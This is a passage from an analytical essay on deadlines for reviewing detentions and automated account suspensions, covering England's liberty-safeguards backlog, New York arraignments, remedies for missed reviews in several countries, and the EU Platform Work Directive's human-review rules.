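Many councils do something like this, using a screening tool from the Association of Directors of Adult Social Services (ADASS). This is sensible when the queue is too long, because councils should assess someone who is trying to leave the building before someone who seems settled. But it makes the 21.1 percent depend partly on how councils sort their cases. A council could raise its rate by always taking the newest application first and leaving the oldest waiting. The average wait is the better measure of whether councils have enough assessors, and the two figures should appear side by side.

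### Where the backlog came from

The system was small for its first five years. Its planners had expected about 21,000 requests a year, according to a commentary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers (2026), and it received about 13,000 in 2013–14. The next year it received ten times as many (Walker, *Rule of law*, 2026).

The cause was the UK Supreme Court's judgment of March 2014 in *Cheshire West*. The case was about three disabled adults whose care was kind and seemed to suit them. One, known as MIG, lived with a carer in an ordinary home, and another, MEG, lived in a small National Health Service residential unit. A majority held that people in this position had been deprived of their liberty under Article 5 of the European Convention. Under the court's "acid test", people who cannot consent are deprived of their liberty if carers constantly supervise and control them and would stop them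 from leaving. It does not matter whether the person objects, how normal the home is or why the restrictions are there.

Almost anyone with advanced dementia in a care home meets that test. Hardly anything had changed for the residents, but homes now had to submit applications for many people they had never thought of as detained, and councils had staffed for the old number of applications.

In 2015–16 councils received 195,840 applications and completed 105,055. At the end of the year 101,740 were waiting, nearly as many as councils had completed that year. Little's law gives a poor estimate of the average wait in such a period, because the people still waiting have not yet added their full waits to the average. The backlog peaked at 131,350 in March 2019.

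Since then councils have nearly kept up with new applications, and the backlog has mostly stayed between 119,000 and 126,000 in recent years. Waits have also stayed long, because even when councils complete as many cases as they receive, each new case has to wait behind, or be ranked among, those already in the queue. In effect, England's councils still have the backlog that built up in the first few years after *Cheshire West*.

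The table uses figures from the department, NHS England and two Local Government Lawyer articles, *Applications for Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards in England continue to rise* and *Applications for Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards increase 11% in single year*. The two rounded numbers come from the published growth rates.

| Year to March | Applications received | Standard applications finished within 21 days | Average wait, all completed applications |
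|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 257,000 | 24% | 148 days |
| 2022 | 270,650 | 20% | 153 days |
| 2023 | about 300,000 | 19% | 156 days |
| 2024 | 332,455 | 19% | 144 days |
| 2025 | 364,900 | 21% | 126 days |

In the last of these years, councils completed 9.3 percent more applications than the year before. This would have greatly reduced the backlog if the number of applications had not risen by 9.8 percent.

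Part of the demand comes from the safeguards' requirement for recurring review. An authorisation lasts a year at most, so a resident who stays for four years needs at least four, each with its own set of assessments. Earlier assessments can sometimes be reused. In 2024–25 Devon renewed 168 authorisations this way because everyone involved agreed that little had changed. In 2019 Parliament passed a replacement scheme that would allow a first renewal of up to a year and later ones of up to three years. The government planned to start it in April 2022, then postponed it without setting a new date. Longer intervals would free assessors to see people who have never had a review, but people who have had one would be checked less often.

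Reducing the backlog from 118,850 open applications to 21,000 means completing about 98,000 more applications than arrive. To do this over three years, with applications arriving at the present rate, councils would need to complete about 397,500 a year, some 12 percent more than they do now. This figure understates the work because it assumes that the number of applications stops growing and that half will still close without any assessment. Many of those close only because the person has died or moved during the wait. If councils reached everyone within three weeks, fewer applications would close this way and more people would need assessing. At the present rate of about 440 full assessments a day, fully assessing everyone now in the backlog would take around nine months, even if no new applications came in.

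CQC found that some councils struggled in 2023–24, but one had no backlog. The national figures don't show how it managed this, and the department warns against using them to judge a council's efficiency. Councils differ in how many care homes they have, how those homes apply and how many assessors they can hire.

### The overruling of Cheshire West

On 2 June 2026, seven Supreme Court justices unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland had asked whether the health minister there could issue a new code of practice allowing people who lack legal capacity to consent to their confinement by showing that they were content. The court held that he could, and went further by discarding the acid test from *Cheshire West*.

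The court's reasons were legal. UK law defines deprivation of liberty by its meaning in Article 5, so British judges have to follow the European Court of Human Rights, which had never adopted an acid test. It weighs all the circumstances, as it did for Guzzardi on his island. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), the majority in 2014 had been wrong to ignore whether the person objects, how normal the setting is, what the restrictions are for and whether the person is kept in by their own condition rather than somebody else's decision. The majority had also been wrong to treat a lack of legal capacity as a lack of consent. Someone who can't weigh up a care plan may still know, and be able to show, whether they are happy where they live. On this view, neither MIG nor MEG had been deprived of her liberty. The justices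 left open whether the third person, P, had been.

The court rarely departs from its own precedent, so it also needed grounds for doing so. It cited the legal error, the practical difficulties and unjust costs, and the fact that public authorities cannot take a case to the European Court to have such an error corrected. The costs helped to justify reopening the question, but the court based its answer on the European case law. The justices were wary of letting practical aims shape the definition of detention. They understood why the 2014 majority had wanted vulnerable people to have regular independent reviews, but thought this was no reason to stretch the definition.

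Some critics dispute the reading of the European cases. The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers point out that nobody showed the court a European decision that denied protection to someone just because they appeared content, when that person lacked legal capacity and their guardian's decision to place them in a home was invalid. But they also note that the European Court has never found a deprivation of liberty in a care setting other than a hospital or care home, which supports the new result for someone like MIG. Peter Bartlett, a professor of mental health law whom Walker quotes, thinks it unrealistic to expect detailed guidance from a court that covers countries with very different care systems. Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, thinks the court arguably permitted a violation of Magna Carta's guarantee that nobody shall be detained except by the law of the land, because it let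 a person lose protection by appearing content.

I think the practical objection is the most serious. Oliver Lewis, who represented three disability charities in the case, told Walker that people who don't use speech may be misunderstood, and that residents may seem to agree because they are under pressure or afraid of the staff they depend on. The court anticipated some of this: nobody may infer consent where there is serious doubt about a person's attitude, and sedatives that could suppress an objection count against inferring it. But someone has to notice the doubt first, and the council's assessors come only if the home or hospital applies. The staff who run the confinement therefore now make the first judgement about whether the resident is content with it. Under the acid test, staff also had to apply, but they had to consider locked doors and supervision, which are much easier to see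 than consent.

Restrictions on people who fall outside the new definition still have to be necessary and proportionate, and councils should review their care plans at least once a year. But according to the barristers, these people lose an independent assessment of their best interests, representation, and legal aid that does not depend on their income.

The new definition applied at once, with no grace period (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*). In *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) expects significantly fewer authorisations in the long term, but asks staff to keep referring borderline cases and councils to review existing authorisations that may no longer be needed. This adds work for the same assessors, so the backlog could well grow before it shrinks. ADASS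 (2026) also expects the system to concentrate "in time" on a smaller group, mainly people who are unhappy with their care or object to it.

There are no national figures yet on the caseload since the judgment. The newest statistics, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England* (2026), came out in November but stop at the end of March, two months before the judgment. Courts have begun to apply the new test, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post-AGNI case tracker* (2026) lists a growing number of judgments, nearly all of which depend on the facts of the individual case.

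When the figures arrive, they will need careful reading because they will leave out people who no longer qualify. If applications fall by half and councils keep their assessors, the backlog will shrink quickly and the share of reviews completed on time will rise. That would benefit the people who still qualify, but the others would not get a review any sooner.

### New York's 24 hours

New York City has a much shorter deadline. State law requires the police to bring an arrested person before a court "without unnecessary delay", but for years this requirement did little to speed up the process. After the federal appeals court accepted 72 hours, lawyers from the Legal Aid Society, which defends people who cannot pay for a lawyer, relied on the state statute instead of the federal constitution. In *People ex rel. Maxian v. Brown* (1991), New York's highest court agreed that the necessary steps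 could be finished within 24 hours. It held that a longer delay before arraignment is presumed unnecessary unless the authorities can explain it, and that a person held longer without an explanation is entitled to release.

| | English care safeguards | New York City arraignments |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 21 days from the application, or 7 days if urgent | 24 hours from the arrest |
| Who starts the clock | The home or hospital | The police |
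| What has to happen | Six assessments by at least two people | One hearing, usually short |
| When reviewers work | Each council decides | Courts sit in the daytime and evening, including weekends |
| What officials can measure | The wait for each application, but not compliance with the 7 days | The hours from each arrest to arraignment |
| If the review is late | The application stays in the queue | The detainee can ask a judge for release |

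The comparison is unfair to the councils in one respect, because their assessments can take longer than an arraignment. Before an arraignment, the police take fingerprints, a prosecutor drafts the charge and a defence lawyer meets the client, but the hearing may last only minutes. Finding out what a person with dementia wants can take several visits and conversations with the family. Nobody could do that properly for every resident within 24 hours of an application.

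The other differences between New York and England result from choices. New York keeps courts open in the evening and at weekends because arrests happen then. The time of arrest is recorded in every case, so a defence lawyer can tell when the 24-hour deadline has passed. For England's urgent cases, even the department does not have the starting date.

Release also gives the authorities a reason to prevent a queue from forming. The prosecution can continue, but police don't want to let suspects go because the paperwork was late. A long queue would cause trouble even without that rule, since people awaiting arraignment fill the holding cells and need guards. By Little's law, a city that arraigns everyone in 24 hours on average has one day's arrests in custody, and if the wait doubles, it needs room for two days' arrests. In England, a care home resident whose application is waiting lives in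 the same room and eats the same meals as before. The delay costs the council almost nothing in the short run, and even the resident may not notice it. A suspended courier's account is similar to the care home case, because the company can leave it locked for months without needing more space.

New York's rule also has a weakness, because it lets the authorities hold people longer if they can explain the delay. In June 2020, when the police made mass arrests at protests during the pandemic, the Legal Aid Society asked a court to free people who had waited more than 24 hours in Manhattan. The judge accepted the emergency as an explanation and refused, so the rule did not protect people in a week when many needed it. The rule also doesn't prove that the city meets its limit in ordinary weeks. The share of people who wait more than 24 hours is a better measure than the average time from arrest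 to arraignment, which can stay below 24 hours even when a sizeable minority waits longer.

### People missing from the figures

All these rates leave out anyone whose case never entered the system. England's statistics start with an application, so if a care home never applies for a resident, the council has no deadline to miss. Any punctuality rate for 2013–14 would have covered only the 13,000 or so cases the system handled that year. Under the definition the Supreme Court adopted in March 2014, well over 100,000 other people were probably also being deprived of their liberty without a review.

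The safeguards also apply only in care homes and hospitals. If someone is deprived of their liberty in supported housing or a private home, the Court of Protection, which handles cases about people without mental capacity, is the only body that can authorise it. The councils' statistics do not include those cases.

People can also drop out of the count after they have entered it. The backlog that councils reported in March 2025 differs by almost 16,000 applications from the one implied by their own figures. In South Gloucestershire, staff found that an error from 2022 had left some records open, and correcting it accounts for part of a 28 percent fall in the council's unfinished applications. Northumberland had the opposite problem and found applications from the previous year that it had entered too late to report. Someone who looked only at the totals might mistake South Gloucestershire's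 correction for faster reviews.

The average wait covers only completed applications, so a person who has been waiting for two years doesn't affect it until the council closes the file. While a backlog is growing, the average can therefore understate how long people in the queue have been waiting. Publishing the age of open cases would solve this, and councils already have the date they received each application.

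In New York, the police release many people accused of minor offences with a ticket that tells them when to come to court. These people can wait weeks for arraignment, but they wait at home, so it makes sense to leave them out of a measure of time in custody. Leaving them out means that the average can change when the police issue more tickets, even if nobody in custody gets to court any faster.

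The safest way to measure how often human reviews meet their deadlines is to start with the automated system's log of every restriction it has imposed. If a delivery company counts only appeals, it will miss a suspended driver who gave up looking for the appeal form. Starting with all suspensions would include that driver, whose account has been locked for 40 days without any employee opening the case.

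## What happens when a deadline is missed

A missed deadline changes nothing for the driver who has had no access to the account for 40 days unless a rule sets a consequence. Legal systems have tried throwing out evidence, paying compensation, threatening officials with contempt of court, releasing the detainee and permanently ending the prosecution. The milder consequences often barely affect the authorities. Scotland stopped permanently ending prosecutions, the harshest consequence, because it was too drastic.

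### Evidence found before the deadline

In the United States, the government's burden of justifying a delay beyond 48 hours matters only if failing to meet it has consequences. A defendant may ask the court to exclude the evidence, as Roberto Pabon did in *United States v. Pabon*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in 2017.

Vermont state police arrested Pabon at about 1 a.m. on 21 March 2014 on suspicion of carrying drugs inside his body. Two hospital doctors saw no sign of drugs on an X-ray, and a judge at first refused a warrant for a CT scan. A third doctor then called the X-ray inconclusive, the judge granted the warrant that evening, and the scan suggested that Pabon was carrying packages. About 24 hours after the arrest, he began to pass the packages, which held nearly 100 grams of cocaine and heroin. But the police waited until about 4 p.m. on 23 March, some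 63 hours after the arrest, to ask a judge whether they had grounds to detain him.

The appeals court refused to exclude the evidence. A court can exclude evidence only if the breach led to its discovery, and the police had found most of the drugs well before the 48 hours ran out. The judges left open whether a breach of the 48-hour rule can ever justify exclusion. The US Supreme Court had left the same question open in 1994, in a case where the suspect confessed on the fourth day after his arrest. Pabon had already served his 30-month sentence when he lost the appeal, and the police faced no consequence in that case for being 15 hours late.

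The court did reject the government's claim that the search warrants counted as a review of the detention. A judge who approves a search decides whether it is likely to turn up evidence, not whether the person detained has committed a crime. The same judge dealt with Pabon's case three times on the first day without reviewing his detention.

Excluding evidence is a weak way to enforce a review deadline, even when a court agrees to do it. It removes only the evidence the police obtain after the deadline, so it gives them a reason to stop questioning a suspect after 48 hours but little reason to release the suspect. It also does nothing for people who never stand trial, such as Donald McLaughlin, whom Riverside County released without charges.

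### One pound for an unlawful detention

People who never stand trial can receive compensation, but under English law the amount can be very small. In March 2006 the Home Office detained Shepherd Kambadzi, a Zimbabwean who had served a sentence for assault and sexual assault, in order to deport him. It held him for 27 months. Its published policy required five reviews in the first month and one every month after that.

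According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Kambadzi v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), officials should have reviewed Kambadzi's detention 27 times before a judge first heard his claim, but they had reviewed it only ten times. Officials of the required rank did only six of those reviews, and two of the six contained serious factual errors, leaving four sound reviews out of 27. The judge found about 19 months of the detention unlawful but declined to order the release of Kambadzi, who later got bail in separate proceedings.

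The Supreme Court ruled for Kambadzi by three votes to two. The majority held that his detention was unlawful during the periods when no review took place, because the reviews were meant to ensure that it was lawful. It did not matter that the Home Office had good grounds to hold him. But a review by an official of too low a rank did not make the detention unlawful if that was the only defect.

Lord Brown, with whom Lord Rodger agreed, dissented. He thought the policy entitled Kambadzi to a review but not to release. On this view, a properly detained person remains lawfully detained until someone orders their release or they prove a right to it. The argument is coherent, and it avoids calling a detention unlawful when every review would have upheld it. But it would also have let the Home Office skip reviews without owing detainees anything, unless someone could show that a review would have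 led to release. Knights (2011), in *Case Comment*, welcomed the majority's decision for this reason.

Kambadzi may still have received very little money from the majority's ruling. The justices left the amount of damages for later, but said it would be nominal if the Home Office would have kept him in detention anyway. They applied the rule from *Lumba v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), which the UK Supreme Court had decided two months earlier. Between 2006 and 2008, the Home Office had published a policy that favoured releasing foreign prisoners after their sentences while secretly applying another that kept nearly all of them in detention. Two of these prisoners, Walumba Lumba and Kadian Mighty, sued. The court held that the secret policy made their detention unlawful, but awarded each man £1 because the Home Office could and would have detained them under a lawful policy.

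Only three of the nine justices in *Lumba* agreed with both parts of that result. Three thought the men had no claim, because they would have been detained anyway. The other three thought the men deserved more than £1, to mark the importance of the right. Knights notes that Lord Hope, in Kambadzi's case, expressly left room for a larger sum.

It makes sense to compensate people only for actual loss, because someone whom every reviewer would have kept in detention has lost a procedure but no time at liberty. However, a court then has to work out what a reviewer would have decided, relying largely on the files of the authority that failed to hold the review. The rule also means that missing a review costs the authority little in most cases, and the authority cannot know which cases will be expensive unless it does the reviews.

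The same incentive applies to a company. Suppose a check costs the delivery app $10, a late check costs a wrongly suspended driver $600 in lost earnings, and 35 percent of overdue suspensions are wrongful, as in the example of the weaker review team. If one in 50 wrongly suspended drivers makes a successful claim, the company expects to pay 0.35 × 0.02 × $600, or $4.20, for each check it skips. Skipping checks is cheaper until nearly one in 20 of those drivers claims successfully. A fixed payment for every late review, whatever the review would have found, would make skipping more expensive. Parliament imposed a similar penalty in 1679, when it made a jailer who missed the deadline owe the prisoner £100.

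### Juan T.R. and the threat of contempt

Damages come after the harm, but a judge who finds that officials missed a deadline can order them to act at once. If they disobey, the judge can hold them in contempt of court. Civil contempt pressures them to comply, for example through a daily fine, or compensates anyone harmed by the disobedience, while criminal contempt punishes them for disobeying.

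Federal judges in Minnesota relied on this threat in early 2026. The Trump administration had sent about 3,000 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents to the state in Operation Metro Surge. Detained immigrants filed more than a thousand habeas corpus petitions, according to *Can ICE hold detainees indefinitely?* (Augustine, 2026).

A petitioner whom the court calls Juan T.R. came from Ecuador as a minor in 1999, according to KAXE (2026), a Minnesota radio station. *Juan T.R. v. Noem* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, records what happened to his petition.

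| Date in January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Juan files a habeas petition |
| 12 | The government's deadline to answer passes without an answer |
| 14 | The court orders a bond hearing within seven days, or else immediate release |
| 21 | The seven days end with neither a hearing nor a release |
| 26 | The court orders ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, to appear in person on the 30th, unless ICE releases Juan first |
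| 28 | After both sides confirm that Juan is free, the court cancels the hearing |

The government faced no penalty for missing the first two deadlines. In the third order, the judge told a named senior official to come to Minneapolis and explain why he should not be held in contempt, as Karnowski (2026) reported for the Associated Press. ICE released Juan within two days. The timing suggests that the threat worked, though the judge needed a third order to get what the second had already required. When Juan asked for a hearing about the hardship the delay had caused him, the judge declined to schedule one and told him to file a motion if he wanted money.

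### Counting the violated orders

Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz cancelled the hearing and attached a list of 96 orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases since 1 January. He warned that the list probably contained mistakes because busy judges had compiled it in a hurry.

Daniel Rosen, the federal government's chief prosecutor in Minnesota, replied by email on 9 February that the list was badly wrong. One of his lawyers had checked the first 12 cases on the list, which Rosen called "a statistically strong sample". One case was a duplicate. In eight of the other 11, Rosen wrote, ICE had released the person on time, and in six of those eight there was no violation.

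The sample, which included Juan's case, was not strong. Rosen's office took the cases from the top of a list that runs roughly in order of case number, and each of the 12 entries shows only one violated order, while some later entries show three or four. Even if the eleven cases had been chosen at random, finding six clean ones would be compatible with anything from about a quarter to about four-fifths of the whole list being clean. By Rosen's own account, two of the eleven people got out after the deadline, and in two other cases the government had missed an interim step or filed a report late.

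Schiltz then asked every judge to recheck the cases and had his own clerks check the answers independently. In its order of 26 February, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota acknowledged mistakes in both directions and gave a corrected count of 97 violated orders in 66 of the listed cases. Eight cases were removed from the list, compared with about 40 if Rosen's sample had been representative. The court also listed 113 further violated orders in 77 other cases, most of them from after the January warning. This was not a neutral audit, because the judges were checking their own work, but they reviewed every case on the list, whereas Rosen's office had looked at 12.

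The two counts add up to 210 violated orders in 143 cases. The counts do not show the compliance rate, because the court did not say how many orders its judges had issued in total. The counts also combine late paperwork with late releases, which matter much more to the person detained.

The violation rate is easier to estimate in New Jersey, where a federal judge made the Justice Department review its own record. A senior official reported 52 violations across 547 cases since December 2025, or about 9.5 per 100 cases, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which follows changes in US immigration policy. Because the count is the government's own, it is probably not inflated. The violations included a missed bond hearing, transfers that judges had forbidden and one deportation.

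### Incompetence and its remedies

Threats work poorly on people who fail to comply because they are overwhelmed. In September 2026 Schiltz told *The New York Times* that "most, if not all" of the noncompliance had been due to incompetence, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In his February order, he had blamed the administration for sending thousands of agents without preparing for the lawsuits that would follow.

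In February a federal judge, Laura Provinzino, ordered ICE to release Rigoberto Soto Jimenez and return his belongings. The order reached Matthew Isihara, an army lawyer on loan to the Justice Department, the next morning. He was supposed to forward it to ICE's legal office, which would tell the detention centre in El Paso, Texas. He never did, according to Lawfare, and Soto Jimenez's lawyer emailed the detention centre herself. ICE released Soto Jimenez in Texas without his identity documents, although the judge had ordered it to fly him back to Minnesota.

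Provinzino held Isihara in contempt and ordered him to pay $500 a day until the government returned the documents, CBS News reported. The government confirmed their return a day later, so he paid nothing, according to Law&Crime. The government still appealed, arguing that its lawyers do not personally guarantee an agency's obedience and that a court should not use contempt to set a lawyer against the client, Bloomberg Government reported in *DOJ Says Its Lawyers Can't Guarantee Agency Follows Court Orders*. The objection has some force, since Isihara did not run the detention centre. But the failure had been his, and the fine got the documents returned within a day, which the original order had not done.

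The New Jersey judge tried a remedy better suited to violations caused by incompetence. After finding 17 transfers that broke court orders, he required senior officials at ICE and the prosecutor's office to confirm in writing, under penalty of perjury, that they had received each new order barring a transfer, passed it to the right people and given them legal advice about it. If an order isn't passed on, the missing confirmation reveals the problem before the detainee is transferred.

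### Released and arrested again at the door

By the autumn, some violations had begun to look deliberate. Milton Saltos Velasquez, an asylum seeker from Ecuador, learned on 19 October that a judge had ordered his release. ICE agents arrested him again before he left the federal building in Minneapolis, according to MPR News' *Judge threatens ICE with contempt, sanctions in Minnesota re-arrest case* (2026). His lawyer told the judge, Jeffrey Bryan, who ordered ICE to free him immediately or face possible sanctions. The agents were already driving him to a jail two hours away and had to turn around. ICE officials had told another lawyer that the agency picked suitable people for re-arrest, usually those it had first arrested without a warrant or without good grounds.

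ICE has also restarted detention after a court ordered release, by arresting the person again. MPR News' *Judge weighs contempt after ICE re-arrests man a second time* (2026) describes the case of Ivan, a 27-year-old construction worker from Guatemala whom ICE had released and re-arrested twice. A government lawyer told the judge, John Tunheim, that he preferred "to think of it as a new arrest". Tunheim had written that letting someone take one step out of a cell was "not release in any sense of the term". But two of the four Minnesota judges who had ruled on such arrests found that they did not violate the release orders.

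ICE's Denver office copied the tactic and re-arrested at least 18 people between 27 October and 4 November. On 18 November a federal judge in Colorado held an ICE official and the government in contempt, according to MPR News' *Colorado judge finds ICE in contempt for instant re-arrests* (2026). She imposed no penalty because the head of the office had testified that the practice had stopped, and all 18 were free again by then. The contempt proceedings therefore worked within about two weeks, once a judge had made the responsible official testify.

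All these people had a lawyer who noticed the breach and could reach a judge, but many detainees did not. *Minnesota Immigrants Sent Out of State by ICE* (Magan, Hargarten and colleagues, 2026) found that ICE flew more than half of the people it detained in the Minnesota operation out of the state within 48 hours. It later deported about 71 percent of those it moved, nearly twice the rate for people who stayed. ICE may have chosen to move people who were easier to deport, so the difference does not prove that distance caused the deportations. But distance makes it harder to sue, and Ivan's lawyers said that his transfers between three states had made it difficult to speak with him.

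Even when officials obey an order to hold a late hearing, it may also not help the person detained. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, by September 2026 reporters had found more than 100 cases in which immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, disregarded federal court rulings and refused bond in rubber-stamp decisions. Some federal judges had already stopped ordering hearings. In January, one in Minnesota accepted a man's claim that a hearing would be "no remedy at all" and ordered his immediate release.

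### India's default bail

In India, if investigators miss their 60-day or 90-day deadline for filing the charge sheet, the suspect has a right to release on bail, called default bail, however strong the evidence is. The magistrate only checks whether the deadline has passed, and does not weigh how dangerous the suspect might be, as they would in an ordinary bail decision.

The suspect still has to ask for release and provide whatever security the court requires. The right to release ends once the charge sheet is filed, so the suspect has to ask before then, and a prisoner without a good lawyer may not know that. In 2017 India's Supreme Court held that an oral request is enough and that courts should tell suspects about the right, but this second requirement helps only if magistrates actually tell them.

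The case of Sudha Bharadwaj, a lawyer and trade unionist, shows how much can depend on requesting bail in time. Police arrested her in August 2018 under an anti-terrorism law that lets a special court extend the 90 days to 180. A judge granted the extension, and she applied for default bail before the charge sheet arrived. In December 2021 the Bombay High Court ruled that the judge had lacked the power to extend the deadline and that she was entitled to bail. By then she had spent more than three years in detention, first under house arrest and then in jail. The court refused default bail to eight co-defendants because, in its view, they had not claimed it in time.

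India's annual prison statistics count people released on bail but do not separate default bail from other kinds, so they do not show how often the rule frees anyone. Even a count of default bail releases would understate the rule's effect, because investigators probably file many charge sheets on time to prevent a release. Some of these are the unfinished charge sheets that Indian judges have argued about.

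India's Supreme Court also enforced the deadline during the pandemic. In March 2020, it extended the time limits for filing court cases, and one high court concluded that the police had more time for charge sheets too. The Supreme Court disagreed that June and granted the suspect bail. The New York judge accepted the same emergency as an excuse that month, but Indian magistrates applying the ordinary 60-day and 90-day limits do not consider excuses for delay.

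Default bail limits the danger from release because the prosecution continues. The court can set conditions, and since a 2023 ruling it can cancel bail if a later charge sheet shows special reasons to do so. But a suspect could still flee or attack a witness before the court acts, which detention would have prevented.

### Scotland's 110 days

Under Scottish law, a trial for a serious crime used to have to start within 110 days of a court committing the accused to prison to await it. If it did not, the prison had to release the accused, who was then "for ever free from all question or process" for that offence, so a prosecutor could permanently lose a murder case by miscounting the days.

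The rule gave prosecutors a powerful reason to put prisoners' cases first, and Scots were proud of it. But a judge could extend the time if the accused, the judge or an important witness was ill, or for another sufficient reason that was not the prosecutor's fault. By the early 2000s extensions had become common, and defence lawyers often wanted them because they needed longer to prepare. Complete failures to meet the limit seem to have been rare. The number of people the rule freed for good is a poor measure of its effect, because the threat of release mostly worked by making prosecutors act before day 110.

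Lord Bonomy, a senior judge, reviewed the High Court's procedures in 2002. He found that cases had become more numerous and complex and that courts kept postponing trials, sometimes after the witnesses had arrived. In 2004 the Scottish Parliament replaced the old limit for High Court cases with two new ones, requiring a preliminary hearing within 110 days and the start of the trial within 140. Parliament also changed the consequence of a late trial, so that the accused is now entitled to bail but the prosecution can go on.

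The extra 30 days gave lawyers more time to prepare, since a trial that starts on time with unprepared lawyers may have to stop. The change from permanent freedom to bail addressed the risk that a clerical error could deny a victim any trial, though such an error has little to do with whether the accused had spent too long in prison. The US Supreme Court raised a similar concern in *Barker v. Wingo* (1972), calling dismissal for delay an "unsatisfactorily severe remedy" because a guilty person may go free without a trial.

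A very harsh consequence can also weaken the deadline it is meant to protect. When refusing an extension could end a murder case, Scottish judges must have been under considerable pressure to find a sufficient reason to grant one. There are no figures on how often this pressure changed a decision. Refusing is easier when the consequence is release on bail, though Parliament still temporarily added 180 days to the limits during the pandemic.

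### Who carries the risk while a review is late

| Consequence | Does it free the person now? | Does the person have to sue or apply? | Could it release someone dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding evidence | No | Yes, at trial | Yes, if the prosecution then fails |
| Damages | No | Yes, often years later | No |
| Contempt | Often, once a judge threatens it | Yes, and usually with a lawyer | Yes, if the judge ruled only on whether the detention was lawful |
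| Default bail in India | Yes | Yes, before the charge sheet arrives | Yes, but with conditions and a later trial |
| Scotland's rule before 2004 | Yes | In principle, no | Yes, and without any later trial |

Damages are the only consequence in the table that cannot put anyone else at risk, but they leave the person locked up. Every consequence that frees people quickly will sometimes free the wrong ones. Bail is the best compromise among these because it ends the detention without ending the case, so a mistake can still be corrected. Its main weakness in India is that people must apply for it, and an automated system could remove that requirement. The software that suspended the driver records when it did so and could restore the account at hour 72 without a request. EU law already requires police to stop live face recognition and delete the data if a judge refuses approval, although a refusal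 is not the same as a late answer.

A lapse rule, which ends a suspension when its review is overdue, releases some dangerous people, but it also limits the harm to people who were wrongly suspended. Suppose 1,000 drivers' suspensions are overdue for review, 350 of them are wrongful, and the reviewers are ten days behind. Without a lapse rule, the 350 wrongly suspended drivers lose a total of 3,500 days of work. With one, the 650 rightly suspended drivers get a total of 6,500 days on the road before a reviewer reaches their files. The rule doesn't change how late the reviewers are, only whether drivers or customers bear the risk of the delay.

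Which is worse depends on what the 650 did. The 6,500 days may be tolerable if they let a cousin use their account, but not if customers have accused them of assault. The company could therefore let suspensions for identity mismatches lapse and require a new selfie when it restores access. For alleged violence, it could allow a named manager to extend the suspension after reading the complaint. Scotland's experience suggests limiting how often the manager can do this, because extensions that need only a plausible reason tend to become routine.

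## Review deadlines for suspended accounts and platform workers

EU rules now require platforms to answer suspended workers within two weeks, but missing that deadline does not unlock the account. A delivery company that unlocked every account not reviewed within 72 hours would therefore be doing more than any EU law requires. Social media users in the EU have a right to a timely answer, but without a fixed deadline. In most of the United States, neither group has a general right to an answer by a fixed date.

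### The Platform Work Directive, clause by clause

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to companies that use automated systems to organise paid work through an app or website. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

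Under the first protection, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account before it takes effect. The directive has no exception for emergencies, although the US Supreme Court thought this kind of prior approval impractical for arrests. If software detects at 3 a.m. that a stranger has taken over a courier's account, the platform needs someone on duty to lock it, unless national courts decide that a brief security lock is not a restriction.

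The platform must give the worker written reasons without undue delay and no later than the day the decision takes effect. It must also name a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the case.

The platform has to review a decision only on request. The request can come from a worker who disagrees with the decision or, if national law allows it, from a representative such as a union. The platform has two weeks from receiving the request to send a precise, well-founded written reply.

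If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it without delay, and no later than two weeks after making the decision. If correction is impossible, the platform owes adequate compensation. But a decision can be wrong without clearly infringing anyone's rights. For example, a platform might admit that its software misread a photo and still argue that the contract let it suspend people on suspicion.

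The directive's article on these reviews, headed "Human review", only obliges the platform to reply. It doesn't bar the employee who suspended the account from also answering the request, so the worker may never get a review by someone new. The directive does require that staff who oversee the automated systems have the authority to override decisions, and it forbids the platform to dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. This protection could make reviewers less afraid to reinstate a driver, if courts accept that it covers employees who handle individual suspensions.

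In the invented example of the driver with the mismatched selfie, software suspended the account on Friday evening. These rules would make that unlawful because no person made the decision. The email about "identity concerns" came on Saturday morning, a day late, and gave hardly any reasons. But the account worked again the following Thursday, well within both two-week limits. By then the driver had lost about $600, and would have lost about $1,500 over a full two weeks at that rate.

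Platforms that break these rules can be fined. For data protection breaches, the maximum is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as in the EU's general data protection law. Workers can also claim compensation. However, the rules contain no lapse rule, no recurring review of long suspensions and no maximum duration. Every two years, platforms must evaluate how decisions made with their automated systems affect workers, including whether they treat people equally, which could reveal bias that no single review would expose.

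### A correction due before the reply

The two-week limit for replying starts when the worker requests a review, while the two-week limit for correcting the decision starts when the decision is made. If a platform suspends a courier on day 0 and the courier asks for a review on day 10, the reply is due by day 24, but any correction was due by day 14. The platform could therefore admit a mistake within the time allowed for its reply and already be ten days late in correcting it.

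| Worker asks for a review on | Reply due | Correction due, if the time runs from the suspension | Correction due, if the time runs from the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 14 | Day 14 | Day 28 |
| Day 2 | Day 16 | Day 14 | Day 30 |
| Day 10 | Day 24 | Day 14 | Day 38 |
| Day 20 | Day 34 | Day 14 | Day 48 |

The last column shows a reading that platforms might prefer, in which the two weeks start when the platform decides the review. This reading makes the two limits compatible, but it fits the wording poorly, because the clause counts from the adoption of the decision that infringed the worker's rights, which is the suspension. It would also let the platform keep the courier in the example locked out for 38 days.

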